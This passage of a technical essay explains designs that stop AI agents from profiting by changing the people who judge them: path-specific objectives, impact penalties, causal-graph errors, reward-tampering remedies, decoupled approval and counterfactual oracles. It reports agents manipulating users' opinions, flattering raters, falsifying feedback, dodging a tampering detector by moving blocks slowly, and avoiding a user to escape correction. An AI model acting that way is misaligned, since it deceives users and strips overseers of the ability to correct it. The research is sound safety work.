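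The test is correct because there is no impact incentive if either path is missing, and there can be one if both exist. If the decision cannot affect the variable, the variable has the same value under every policy. If the decision cannot affect any utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at distance zero from itself. If both paths exist, we can choose functions that copy a decision of 0 or 1 along each path. The optimal policy then has to choose 1, while a baseline of 0 gives the variable a different value.

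For the click example, the tests give these results:

| Node | Admits a control incentive? | Admits an impact incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Influenced opinions, agent scored on actual clicks | yes | yes |
| Influenced opinions, agent scored on hypothetical clicks | no | yes |
| Original opinions, either score | no | no |

Changing the score removes the control incentive on influenced opinions, but the agent may still have an impact incentive on them. If an agent can affect its own score, the impact test rules out an impact incentive only for variables the agent cannot affect at all. A designer who wants to know about side effects therefore has to estimate their size.

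However, the impact test is less sensitive to how an analyst draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learning program in a task with two time steps. If the analyst treats the whole program as an agent that maximizes reward, the future state lies on the path from action to reward and admits a control incentive. The analyst could instead define the agent as only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest estimated value. That estimate depends on the current state and the action, so the future state is no longer on the path, and the program's effect on it counts as a side effect. The program is the same in both cases, and its influence on the future state may be just as well tuned to earning reward. The future state admits an impact incentive in both diagrams.

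### Penalizing change

One way to protect preferences is to add an impact penalty, which penalizes the agent for changing them. The agent then maximizes its utility minus $\lambda\,\delta(W, W')$, where $W'$ is the baseline value of the variable $W$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a change is penalized. In the new panda example, suppose an ordinary click-maximizing agent loses $\lambda$ points for each user who comes to love pandas. The panda posts then score $3.0 - 0.6\lambda$, and the agent switches to cat posts once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.4.

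A high enough penalty makes the agent do nothing. Suppose that cat posts also influence users, making 2% of them fonder of cats. At any $\lambda$ above about 48, an empty page scores better than cat posts. No designer would set the penalty that high to prevent fondness for cats, but one might do so to prevent radicalization if they could not measure it separately from other changes in taste.

Like other impact measures, the penalty gives the agent a reason to control the user's opinions. Carey thinks this is appropriate when the designers have a clear idea of how the variable should behave. If politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, for example, the designers may want the recommender to suppress that content. Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the concern is manipulation by the agent itself, since users can then still discover new interests. Carroll and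 colleagues also warn against making their measure of distance from initial preferences the only goal, because the system would then try to keep preferences static.

Penalties can be easier to estimate than path-specific scores. Carey points out that instead of comparing each user with a counterfactual self, a designer can measure the distribution of opinions under each of the two policies in an experiment and penalize the difference. But this measure misses changes that cancel out. If a feed turned half of a platform's left-wing users right-wing and an equal number of right-wing users left-wing, the distribution would stay the same and the agent would receive no penalty.

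### Forbidding change

A stricter remedy is to rule out influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues propose an objective called constrained real-time reward, in which the agent maximizes the ratings people give at the time but may use only policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would have without the system:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

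Here $H$ is the number of steps. The constraint forbids the agent from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also forbids the AI trainer from nudging Diana off her couch, because the nudge changes how she rates the trainer's actions. In both cases, and in that of Derek, the would-be poet, the best permitted policy is to do nothing.

In the clickbait example too, the constrained agent does nothing. It shows ordinary news, which seems useful, but Carroll and colleagues had defined that as the inactive choice. If they had defined inaction as showing an empty page, the agent could have shown news only if users' preferences would develop exactly as they would with an empty page.

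The constraint leaves room for useful actions when some of them do not affect preferences. Suppose, in an invented extension of Bob's case, that the system can also show him football results, which leave him with his original views just as doing nothing does:

| | Original Bob | Influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Show football results | 12 | −50 |

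The constrained agent now shows football results at every step. But a tutor under the same constraint could not give any lesson that made a pupil more interested in the subject, even if the pupil welcomed that change both before and after the lesson.

### Giving every version of the person a veto

To allow welcome influence, Carroll and colleagues propose a rule called unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ satisfies it if

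$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every reachable } \theta,$$

where $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total of the ratings that a person in cognitive state $\theta$ would give to the whole course of events. Every version of the person that the system could bring about must therefore like the policy at least as much as inaction. Several policies may meet this condition. The full objective, ParetoUD, then requires one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other policy meeting the condition is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the others.

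This rule allows the tutor's lessons if the pupil prefers them to inaction both before and after becoming interested. But it blocks a policy if even one version of the person objects. The original Bob objects to the conspiracy theories, the tired Diana to the nudges, and the Derek who hates being a poet to the encouragement, so only inaction is left in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, its designers may need to ask whether to build it at all.

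Versions of the person who would exist only if the system created them also have a veto. If the influenced Bob rated football results at −120 instead of −50, he would prefer inaction, and the agent could no longer show football results to the original Bob, who likes them. Adding ideal versions of a person, such as a wiser self that nobody could reach, would make the condition even stricter.

In other cases the rule permits too much, because it compares totals. With the ratings in the table, 56 steps of doing nothing are worth 560 to the original Bob. Showing him football results 55 times and conspiracy theories once is also worth $55\times12-100=560$, so he cannot veto this plan. The plan is also Pareto efficient, since the influenced Bob prefers it to seeing only football results. The rule therefore allows the agent to make up for an occasional harmful post with popular content.

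### The case for indifference

These remedies all require the designer to decide how much change to allow, or who may object to it. Indifference doesn't require that decision, and it still stops the agent from searching for effective ways to change people. Stopping that search matters more as the agent gets better at searching. In the example with 1,000 posts and no correlation, the ordinary agent's choice was 2.3 standard deviations more persuasive than average. With a million posts, this rises to 3.4, while the figure for the path-specific agent stays at zero.

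Indifference also allows helpful influence. A path-specific recommender can show someone an article that answers a question and changes their mind, as long as the article scores well for some other reason. An agent under the strict constraint could not show that article. Carroll and colleagues stress that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build tutors and therapy chatbots.

To protect users, an agent penalized for future changes in their preferences must also be able to predict which actions cause those changes. The same knowledge would help an agent manipulate them. In the simulations of Carroll and colleagues, the penalized recommender that looked only one step ahead kept users' preferences less close to the safe shifts than the one that planned further ahead. An indifferent agent does not need to make these predictions, though its designers must make some to compute the baseline.

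### Combining indifference with protection

A designer could subtract an impact penalty from a path-specific score. In the new panda example, the panda posts would then score $1.38 - 0.6\lambda$, and the agent would switch to cats once $\lambda$ exceeded about 0.7. The ordinary agent needed a penalty of 3.4, because the penalty also had to outweigh the clicks that agent gained by changing people. Even a tiny penalty would break ties in favor of leaving people alone, including the tie in the barging experiment.

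But the penalty brings back the control incentive, so the combined agent might discourage a new interest that its own posts had prompted and that the user welcomed.

Screening the posts beforehand avoids this. The platform would test how much each post changes opinions and remove those above a limit, and the agent would maximize its path-specific score over the rest. If the agent cannot affect the test results, no path leads from its choices through the user's opinions to its score. In the panda example, screening would remove the pandas and the agent would show otters, losing less than 0.04 points per user. But testing posts one at a time can miss small changes that build up over months, as the runner's weekly goal did.

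## Errors in the causal graph and missing channels of influence

The proof that a path-specific objective leaves no control incentive on the delicate state applies to the graph the designer drew. Farquhar and colleagues list drawing the graph as one of the obstacles to using their method, because it is unclear how to divide a real setting into variables. If the graph is wrong, the agent may still be rewarded for changing users through a channel the designer overlooked.

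Good predictions do not prove that the graph is right. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of a situation in which a variable $X$ affects the utility. Only one diagram has an arrow from $X$ to the utility. An older standard for causal diagrams requires only that they represent the effects of decisions correctly, so both diagrams meet it. But only the diagram with the arrow shows the control incentive on $X$.

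In the running example, a designer might leave out the arrow from opinions to clicks. The model could still predict that the political feed gets an average of 6 clicks and the apolitical feed 5, by attributing the whole difference to the posts. But the diagram would show no incentive to change opinions, so the designer would keep scoring actual clicks, and the agent would keep getting two of its six clicks by changing people's opinions.

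### Missing arrows and missing variables

A designer who treats opinions as delicate can still miss an arrow into them in the causal graph. The omission does not harm the incentive in the training loop's scoring runs, which use the recorded opinions regardless of what else might have changed them, but it matters when those recorded opinions come from real people. Suppose a platform estimates baseline opinions by surveying a comparison group that sees a default feed, and overlooks that users forward posts to friends in that group. A path then runs from the agent's posts through the comparison group's opinions to the score. The agent gets a higher score for posts that spread to the comparison group and change opinions there in ways that raise the predicted clicks.

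Leaving out a whole variable is harder to notice. The arrow from posts to clicks stands for every channel that the diagram does not show separately. If the designer forgets mood, habit or trust in the platform, any effect that posts have on clicks through these variables counts as part of the approved arrow, and the agent is rewarded for it.

Suppose the platform in the running example also has an alarming feed, which leaves opinions alone but makes users anxious, and anxious users keep scrolling. With invented numbers, the clicks out of ten posts are:

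| Feed | Actual clicks | Opinions held at baseline | Opinions and mood held at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Political | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Alarming | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

An ordinary agent shows the political feed. If the designer holds only opinions at baseline, the agent switches to the alarming feed, which the ordinary agent does not show. It shows the apolitical feed only when the designer holds mood at baseline too. A platform that monitored only opinions would see them stop changing and might conclude that the new objective had worked.

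A recommender can also influence users through other people. When Gauthier and colleagues moved users from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one, 11.7% of them ended up following conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. These accounts keep influencing users after the recommender has led users to follow them, but a graph with only posts, opinions and clicks has no node for them. Adding the node doesn't establish how it responds to the recommender's policy. *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026), which studies policies that change who is connected to whom, notes that models consistent with the same data can predict different networks under a new policy.

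A node can also be present but too coarse. In the same experiment, party allegiance did not change, but users who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. If a platform's "opinions" node recorded only party allegiance, holding it at baseline would still reward the algorithm for clicks gained through changes like this one. The node for the smoker's belief about cancer was too broad, so cutting it also removed the reward for informing people.

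### Hidden common causes

Forgetting a variable can also bias estimates of how the remaining variables affect each other. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) explains that removing a variable from a graph leaves a hidden common cause of any two variables it directly affects. If a designer forgets mood, which affects both opinions and clicks, any estimate of how opinions affect clicks will be biased.

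This bias can reward persuasion even when the designer holds opinions at baseline. In an invented example, 80% of users are casual readers and 20% are devoted ones, but the platform doesn't record which. Everyone starts with the same opinion. A neutral post changes nobody's mind, while a persuasive post changes the minds of all the casual readers and none of the devoted ones. The table gives the probability that each group would click if it kept its original opinion:

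| | Casual readers | Devoted readers | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Persuasive post | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The platform estimates each post's score from people who saw the post and still hold the original opinion. After the persuasive post, only devoted readers still hold it, and they click a lot on anything. Reluctant clickers change their minds and drop out of the estimate, which raises the persuasive post's score, so the agent prefers it. Assigning posts at random would not help, because the post itself affects who stays in the estimate. Recording who is a casual reader would not be enough either, because no casual reader keeps the original opinion after the persuasive post, so the platform would have no data for estimating the 0.2.

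### The sword and the mace

An agent can also benefit from manipulation even when the causal graph is correct. In *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman illustrate this with a mobile game. A patented method for selling items in such games matches a new player against a skilled opponent who uses an expensive item. The new player loses, decides the item made the difference, and buys it.

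The match can change two things that affect spending: the player's ranking of the items, $R$, and the player's knowledge of how to play, $K$. The designer wants to stop rewarding the matchmaking agent for changing $R$, so the agent's score is the spending predicted from the player's original ranking, $R_0$, and from $K$ as the match left it.

In one version of the game, the opponent has either a longsword or a "Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom", which is flashier and costs more but, as the player knows from the start, is no better in a fight. Losing to either one teaches the player that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same after both matches. Only the flashy sword changes $R$. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so the agent gains nothing by showing the flashy one.

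The construction fails if the flashy weapon is a mace. Maces and swords call for different skills, so a player who loses to a mace starts to learn how to use one. The choice of opponent now changes both $K$ and $R$. If the sword costs 5 and the mace 20, which are invented prices, the possible cases are:

| Opponent's weapon | Knowledge $K$ | Ranking $R$ | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | sword skills | original | 5 |
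| Mace | mace skills | changed | 20 |
| Mace | mace skills | original | never observed |

The score for the mace depends on the last row. A model in which rankings determine spending predicts 5, and the agent has no reason to choose the mace. A model in which knowledge determines spending predicts 20, and the manipulation pays as well as ever. Both models fit every match in the data. So does any mixture of them. If the model gives weight $w$ to rankings and $1-w$ to knowledge, the mace scores

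$$5w + 20(1-w) = 20 - 15w,$$

which is more than the sword's 5 unless $w$ is exactly 1. Knowledge acts as a proxy for the variable that the designer cut. Armstrong and Gorman expect the same whenever the two variables carry information about each other. Holding $R$ at its original value may weaken the link between manipulative actions and predicted spending, but there is no general reason for it to remove the link.

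The knowledge model could even be correct. Players who have learned to use a mace might buy one without thinking it better than a sword. The spending would then result from a path the designer had approved, and 20 would be the right score. We cannot tell this case from manipulation using the data.

This is an estimation problem, and it needs a different remedy from an error in the graph. The graph includes both variables, and the designer has cut the correct arrow. An experiment might supply the missing row, for instance by teaching some players to use the mace without first having them lose to one. If the designer had left rankings out of the graph, those lessons would not help, because the objective would have no ranking to hold at its original value.

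### Rare and impossible combinations

With enough players, the missing row may contain a few people, but they will be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who keeps the original ranking because they don't notice which weapon is stronger, but who buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everybody's opponents based on what artists buy, much as the platform scored the persuasive post by its devoted readers.

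The formula for a natural direct effect requires data on people with each combination of values it uses, a requirement that statisticians call positivity. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes chance gaps in a sample, which an analyst may be able to bridge by extrapolation, from structural gaps, which no statistical procedure can fix. Their software uses decision trees to find the groups in which values are missing.

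They tried it on a survey of 6,224 university students, with childhood exposure to violence as the cause and religious involvement as the intermediate variable. The nested counterfactual that gave unexposed students the religious involvement of exposed ones had no gaps, while the one that gave exposed students the religious involvement of unexposed ones had ten. A platform could run such a check before training to find out which scores are supported by data. In the game, the check would find a structural gap for every group of players who met the mace.

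### Side effect or manipulation

Everitt replied in the comments under Armstrong and Gorman's post that an agent can still affect a variable as a side effect, especially when the variable is statistically related to the utility. Everitt and coauthors had renamed their concept the *instrumental* control incentive to distinguish it from such side effects.

Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

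Armstrong's point holds for the game. In the panda example, the path-specific agent showed pandas because users liked the first panda post, and it would have shown them even if nobody's tastes had changed. The matchmaking agent chooses the mace because players who meet it spend more, and they may spend more only because the mace changed their rankings. Everitt's distinction is still correct for the true causal model, but training optimizes a score from an estimated model, which may attribute one variable's effects to another.

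A commenter proposed holding $K$ at its original value as well. This removes knowledge as a proxy and partly avoids the improbable combinations, since the player's knowledge and ranking now both date from before the match. But opponents can raise spending in other ways. An opponent who wins and takes all of the player's possessions forces the player to buy replacements, so the designer would need another node and another cut. Each cut makes the agent less able to increase spending, and the commenter concludes that picking opponents at random would be simpler in practice. Random choice might be acceptable for a game, but a feed of random posts would be of little use.

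The proposal also leaves one proxy, the opponent's weapon, in place. Every player in the data who meets an opponent with a mace has a change in knowledge, ranking or both, so a model can attribute the extra spending directly to the mace. The designer could prevent this only by removing the opponent from the spending model, and then every opponent would score the same.

Another commenter hoped that most graphs would contain some path from the agent's decision to its utility that avoids such variables. Someone replied that the number of nodes on a path depends on how much detail the analyst chose to include. An arrow with no intermediate nodes may hide such a variable.

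### Inferring preferences from behavior

The click example assumes that the recommender has an accurate model of each user's original opinions. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that such a model would be very hard to build from that user's clicks alone. Platforms therefore pool clicks from many people, which makes it harder to separate the opinions users brought with them from those they acquired from earlier posts. Training the model on a single post per user would avoid this problem but leave far less data.

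The recommender also decides what people can choose from. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) uses the example of a food-delivery platform with one sushi restaurant and one pizzeria. Half of the customers always want sushi and half always want pizza. A second sushi restaurant joins, with expensive sushi that nobody orders, and the platform lists it only for customers who have ordered sushi before. In the records, everyone who sees the new restaurant orders from the first sushi restaurant, and everyone who doesn't see it orders pizza. An analyst who ignored how the platform assigned the menus would wrongly conclude that listing the new restaurant makes people want sushi.

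The paper proves that people with fixed preferences could produce any pattern of choices if the menus they see depend on those preferences. Records of users' choices alone therefore cannot establish that a recommender has changed what they want, and the users themselves may not know whether it has. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who discover their preferences from what a provider gives them. If the provider always supplies the same kinds of goods together, these consumers cannot tell which kind they enjoyed.

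Some recent systems model mental states explicitly. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) simulates recommender users with three numbers between 0 and 1, which represent cognitive reserve, emotional satisfaction and self-congruence (roughly, how well the content fits the user's self-image). It updates them after each item. In this simulator, a designer could hold emotional satisfaction at its baseline. But the paper presents the numbers as model-defined states for generating behavior, so doing this would not guarantee anything about a real person's feelings.

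*MTRec* (2025) instead infers a hidden "mental reward" from behavior, assuming that users act to maximize it. Someone who keeps scrolling out of habit would therefore look satisfied. *Mind Modeling* (2026) keeps several competing hypotheses about a user's beliefs, goals and emotions, and revises them as evidence comes in. A designer could score a post under each hypothesis to see whether its rank depends on which one is true.

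Surveys measure mental states separately from clicks. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X in which Piccardi and colleagues put questions about the other party into participants' feeds. Participants answered an average of about 13 questions over ten days. A platform could survey a sample of its users this way and use the answers to check its inferences about the rest.

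### Experiments, sensitivity analysis and bounds

Random exposure solves the menu problem. If the delivery platform listed Chiyo for randomly chosen customers, half of them would still order pizza. But random exposure cannot separate two variables that the same action always changes together, so assigning opponents at random would not fill the missing row of the game. An experimenter would have to vary the lesson and the defeat independently.

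Where no experiment is possible, sensitivity analysis measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst puts a number on the violation, recalculates the result for a range of values, and finds where the preferred action changes. In the game, the number could be $w$. The mace's score rises from 5 to 20 as $w$ falls from 1 to 0, so even a slight departure from the rankings model makes the mace the better choice. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) extends such calculations to repeated actions with several intermediate variables, a setting closer to that of a feed, but the analyst still has to supply the size of the violation.

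These methods mostly take the graph as given. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (Chang, 2026) uses a known or hypothesized graph to estimate bounds more precisely when there are hidden common causes. If the designer forgot to include mood in the graph, the method would give a precise range for the wrong quantity.

Bounds could still make training safer if the agent were scored by the lowest value consistent with the data. The sword scores 5. The mace scores 0, because the data on it don't cover players who keep their original ranking, and those players might spend nothing. The agent therefore chooses the sword. But this rule also penalizes every action whose effects are poorly known, including new posts that people would have been glad to see.

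### Checking the graph

Causal discovery methods infer arrows from data. They might catch a missing arrow between variables that the platform records, but not a variable that it does not record. Without experiments, the data often leave an arrow's direction open too. *Use What You Know* (2026) tested a causal prediction model that accepts partial graphs. Wrongly directed arrows quickly made the model's estimates much worse, while leaving the same arrows unspecified made them worse only gradually.

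Other simulations also suggest that it is safer to include a doubtful connection than to leave it out:

- *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) added two false arrows to a small graph. The range for the effect widened from between 0.01 and 0.41 to between −0.35 and 0.67, but still contained the correct range.
- *Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) tested a procedure that decides which effects data can determine, on 500 random six-variable graphs. Omitting a tenth of the hidden common causes made 3.5% of its positive answers wrong, compared with 0.6% for omitting a tenth of the arrows. The procedure also became overconfident, giving positive answers more often than it did with the correct graph.
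- In a simulated traffic scene, *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) found that omitting one effect of traffic signals badly reduced accuracy, while omitting another made almost no difference.

These tests measure the accuracy of the estimates, not what an agent would gain, but the advice still applies. Adding a doubtful variable to the graph and treating it as delicate may make the agent somewhat less useful, but omitting it may leave a channel of influence open.

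The agent might have learned about channels that the designer has missed. Carey discusses a 2024 result by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that an agent must have learned its environment's causal structure if it performs well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. Designers could in principle extract the causal graph from such an agent. Carey doubts this is possible yet, because real systems do not handle every change and what they have learned is spread across thousands or millions of weights.

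Outside audits can reveal what a feed shows people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US election campaign. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones. But synthetic accounts have no moods or opinions to change, so the audit doesn't measure how the feed influences people.

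A platform that tests the path-specific agent against a default feed could look for missing channels by also measuring variables outside the objective, such as anxiety, sleep or trust in the news. If the agent's users became more anxious and then clicked more than users of the default feed on the same posts, the agent could be getting clicks through a channel missing from the graph.

If the platform kept discarding agents that failed the audit and training new ones, it would tend to keep agents whose influence ran through variables it did not measure.

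## Other designs that keep agents from tampering with human judgment

Researchers have proposed several other ways to stop an agent from gaining by influencing whoever judges it. These designs differ in which causal path they cut, what value they use in its place, what someone has to simulate, and what influence remains. Farquhar and colleagues class many of them as special cases of path-specific objectives, but several fit that description only under extra assumptions.

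### Scoring by fixed preferences

*Agent Incentives* describes a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a frozen preference model, which is trained beforehand. This cuts the path from changes in a user's opinions to the reward. The design requires a prediction for each post, but it doesn't require simulating how opinions would have developed. Like any fixed baseline, the frozen model can lock in old tastes, and a newly trained replacement would learn any tastes that the recommender has created in the meantime.

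A related design uses up-to-date preferences. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it for agents that could alter the program that computes their reward. At each step $k$, the agent

1. reads its present reward function, $\Theta_k$;
2. predicts the states $S_t$ that each possible plan would lead to;
3. adds up the rewards that $\Theta_k$ assigns to those states, including the distant ones;
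4. takes the first action of the best plan, then starts again with whatever reward function is in place at the next step.

The agent therefore maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$, while an ordinary agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ and can gain by changing the later functions $\Theta_t$.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks. A user on the grid corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything.

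The redesigned agent's behavior depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it expects to follow whatever reward function is in place at the time, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks later. If it plans as though the present function will guide all its later actions, a correction makes no difference to its score, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

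For this second version, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no instrumental goal of influencing its reward function if two conditions hold. The reward for a state must not depend on which reward function is in place at that time, and the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. A computer program can meet the second condition, but a person's preferences cannot, because they also affect what the person does. As in the panda example, the agent can gain by changing users' tastes even if it scores every post by their original ones.

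### Counterfactual reward functions

An agent that scores every outcome by its current reward function cannot plan for corrections it expects. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues proposed making an agent's reward-learning process "uninfluenceable", meaning that the agent's actions cannot change the expected result of that process.

One such process uses a counterfactual reward function. The designer picks a safe policy, and the agent predicts which reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed that policy. The agent then uses this function to score the states it actually reaches. On the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected the function, so it gathers diamonds.

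The agent still has an incentive to find out what that function would have been. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user. It may also ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

### Decoupled approval

Designers can also keep asking a human judge but prevent the agent's action from affecting its own rating. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the judge rates how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximize the next rating. At each step,

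1. the agent draws two actions separately from its policy, one to take and one to ask about, called the query;
2. it takes the first action, which may tamper with the rating process;
3. the judge rates the query, and the agent receives that rating with any distortion the first action caused;
4. training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating.

Suppose an assistant can give a plain reply, which deserves a rating of 6 out of 10, or a flattering one, which deserves 4. Flattery puts the user in a good mood, which adds 4 points to a rating. The assistant flatters with probability $p$. With these invented numbers, the average ratings are:

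| Training method and effect of the good mood | Plain reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: the user rates the reply just given | 6 | 8 |
| Decoupled: the mood raises every rating | $6+4p$ | $4+4p$ |
| Decoupled: the mood raises only ratings of flattery | 6 | $4+4p$ |

Ordinary training favors flattery. In the second row, flattery raises both averages equally, so the plain reply stays 2 points ahead.

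Uesato and colleagues prove this for any tampering that shifts all ratings by the same amount. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the true rating of query $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the shift caused by the action taken. A standard learning method, the policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the rating times $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$, the direction that makes the query more likely. Because the query and the action are independent, the average update is

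$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1. So on average, the agent learns as if nobody had tampered with the ratings.

The third row of the table violates the assumption. The flattering reply gets the higher rating once $p$ exceeds 0.5, so an assistant that already flatters more than half the time learns to flatter more. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method still works if the agent rarely chooses such actions.

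### The apple experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, and collecting it ends the episode. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback the agent receives, so the agent can falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

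| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it could not falsify | 6% | 14.8 |

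The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupling brought the policy gradient agent down to that level. But approval without decoupling accounted for most of the reduction, because it removed the reward for setting up later chances to tamper. Agents trained with approval alone picked apples as intended and falsified the feedback only when they came across a block on the way.

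The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving each block a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

The ratings in this experiment came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, so they were far more accurate than a person's would be. A person might also find it harder to rate a query than an action the agent has taken, because nobody sees what the query would have led to.

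### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a stricter separation in 2017, for systems that answer questions. Suppose people ask such a system, or "oracle", to predict next month's price of a stock. If investors act on the prediction, the oracle can earn a high score for accuracy by announcing a price that investors will then bring about. A counterfactual oracle avoids this as follows:

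1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone may read it.
3. If nobody may read it, a program waits for the actual price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If people may read it, they can use the answer, but the oracle gets no reward.

Uesato and colleagues describe the rule as never using an answer for training feedback if a supervisor has seen it. This cuts the path from the answer through its readers to the score. Nobody has to simulate a world without readers, because training uses real cases in which nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating readers, though the answers people do read still influence them. The method works only for questions whose answers a program can later check, so it cannot reward an assistant for advice that only a person can judge.

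### Shorter horizons

Much influence on people takes time to pay off, so designers might simply train agents to ignore later rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the opposite case, in which an agent scores each step by the person's current preferences over a long horizon. The person has two possible cognitive states, the original $\theta_0$ and the influenced $\theta_1$. Transitions are deterministic, a single action in some reachable state $s_\Delta$ causes the change, and the change is permanent. Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average reward per step, over an endless future, of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$. If some policy $\pi$ satisfies

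$$\bar r(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_1) - \max_{\pi'}\, \bar r(\pi', s_0, \theta_0) > \epsilon,$$

where $s'_\Delta$ is the state just after the change, $s_0$ is the starting state, $\epsilon$ is positive, and $\pi'$ ranges over policies that never cause the change, then every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

If the influenced person can be made to give higher ratings in the long run, a sufficiently patient agent will influence them, because the initial loss is fixed while the total gain grows with every step. For example, converting Bob to conspiracy theories loses 110 points at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains 90 at each later step. If his conversion were permanent, the total gain would exceed the loss from the third step on.

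A shorter horizon removes incentives of this kind, and it also prevents an agent from learning any influence that takes more steps than the horizon covers. But it can also leave out the later losses that influence causes, as in the clickbait case. In an example with invented numbers, a user who trusts the feed clicks on news with probability 0.5 and on clickbait with probability 0.7. One piece of clickbait destroys that trust, and the probabilities fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

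An agent that considers only the next click always shows clickbait and gets an expected $0.7 + 9\times0.2 = 2.5$ clicks from ten posts. An agent that looks two posts ahead shows news, because news followed by clickbait gets 1.2 expected clicks and two pieces of clickbait get 0.9. If it replans before each post, it shows news every time and gets an expected 5 clicks. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

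### One step at a time, with a foresighted judge

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It combines a one-step horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead:

1. The agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and receives any immediate reward, $r^I(s,a)$.
2. An overseer estimates how much the action will help later on, without seeing what it leads to, and gives this estimate as the approval $r^A(s,a)$.
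3. Training makes the agent maximize $r^I + r^A$ for this step alone, and no later reward counts towards it.

The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. These can include plans the overseer could not carry out. If the approval equals the return an expert would get from the next state onward, an optimal *MONA* agent does at least as well as the expert.

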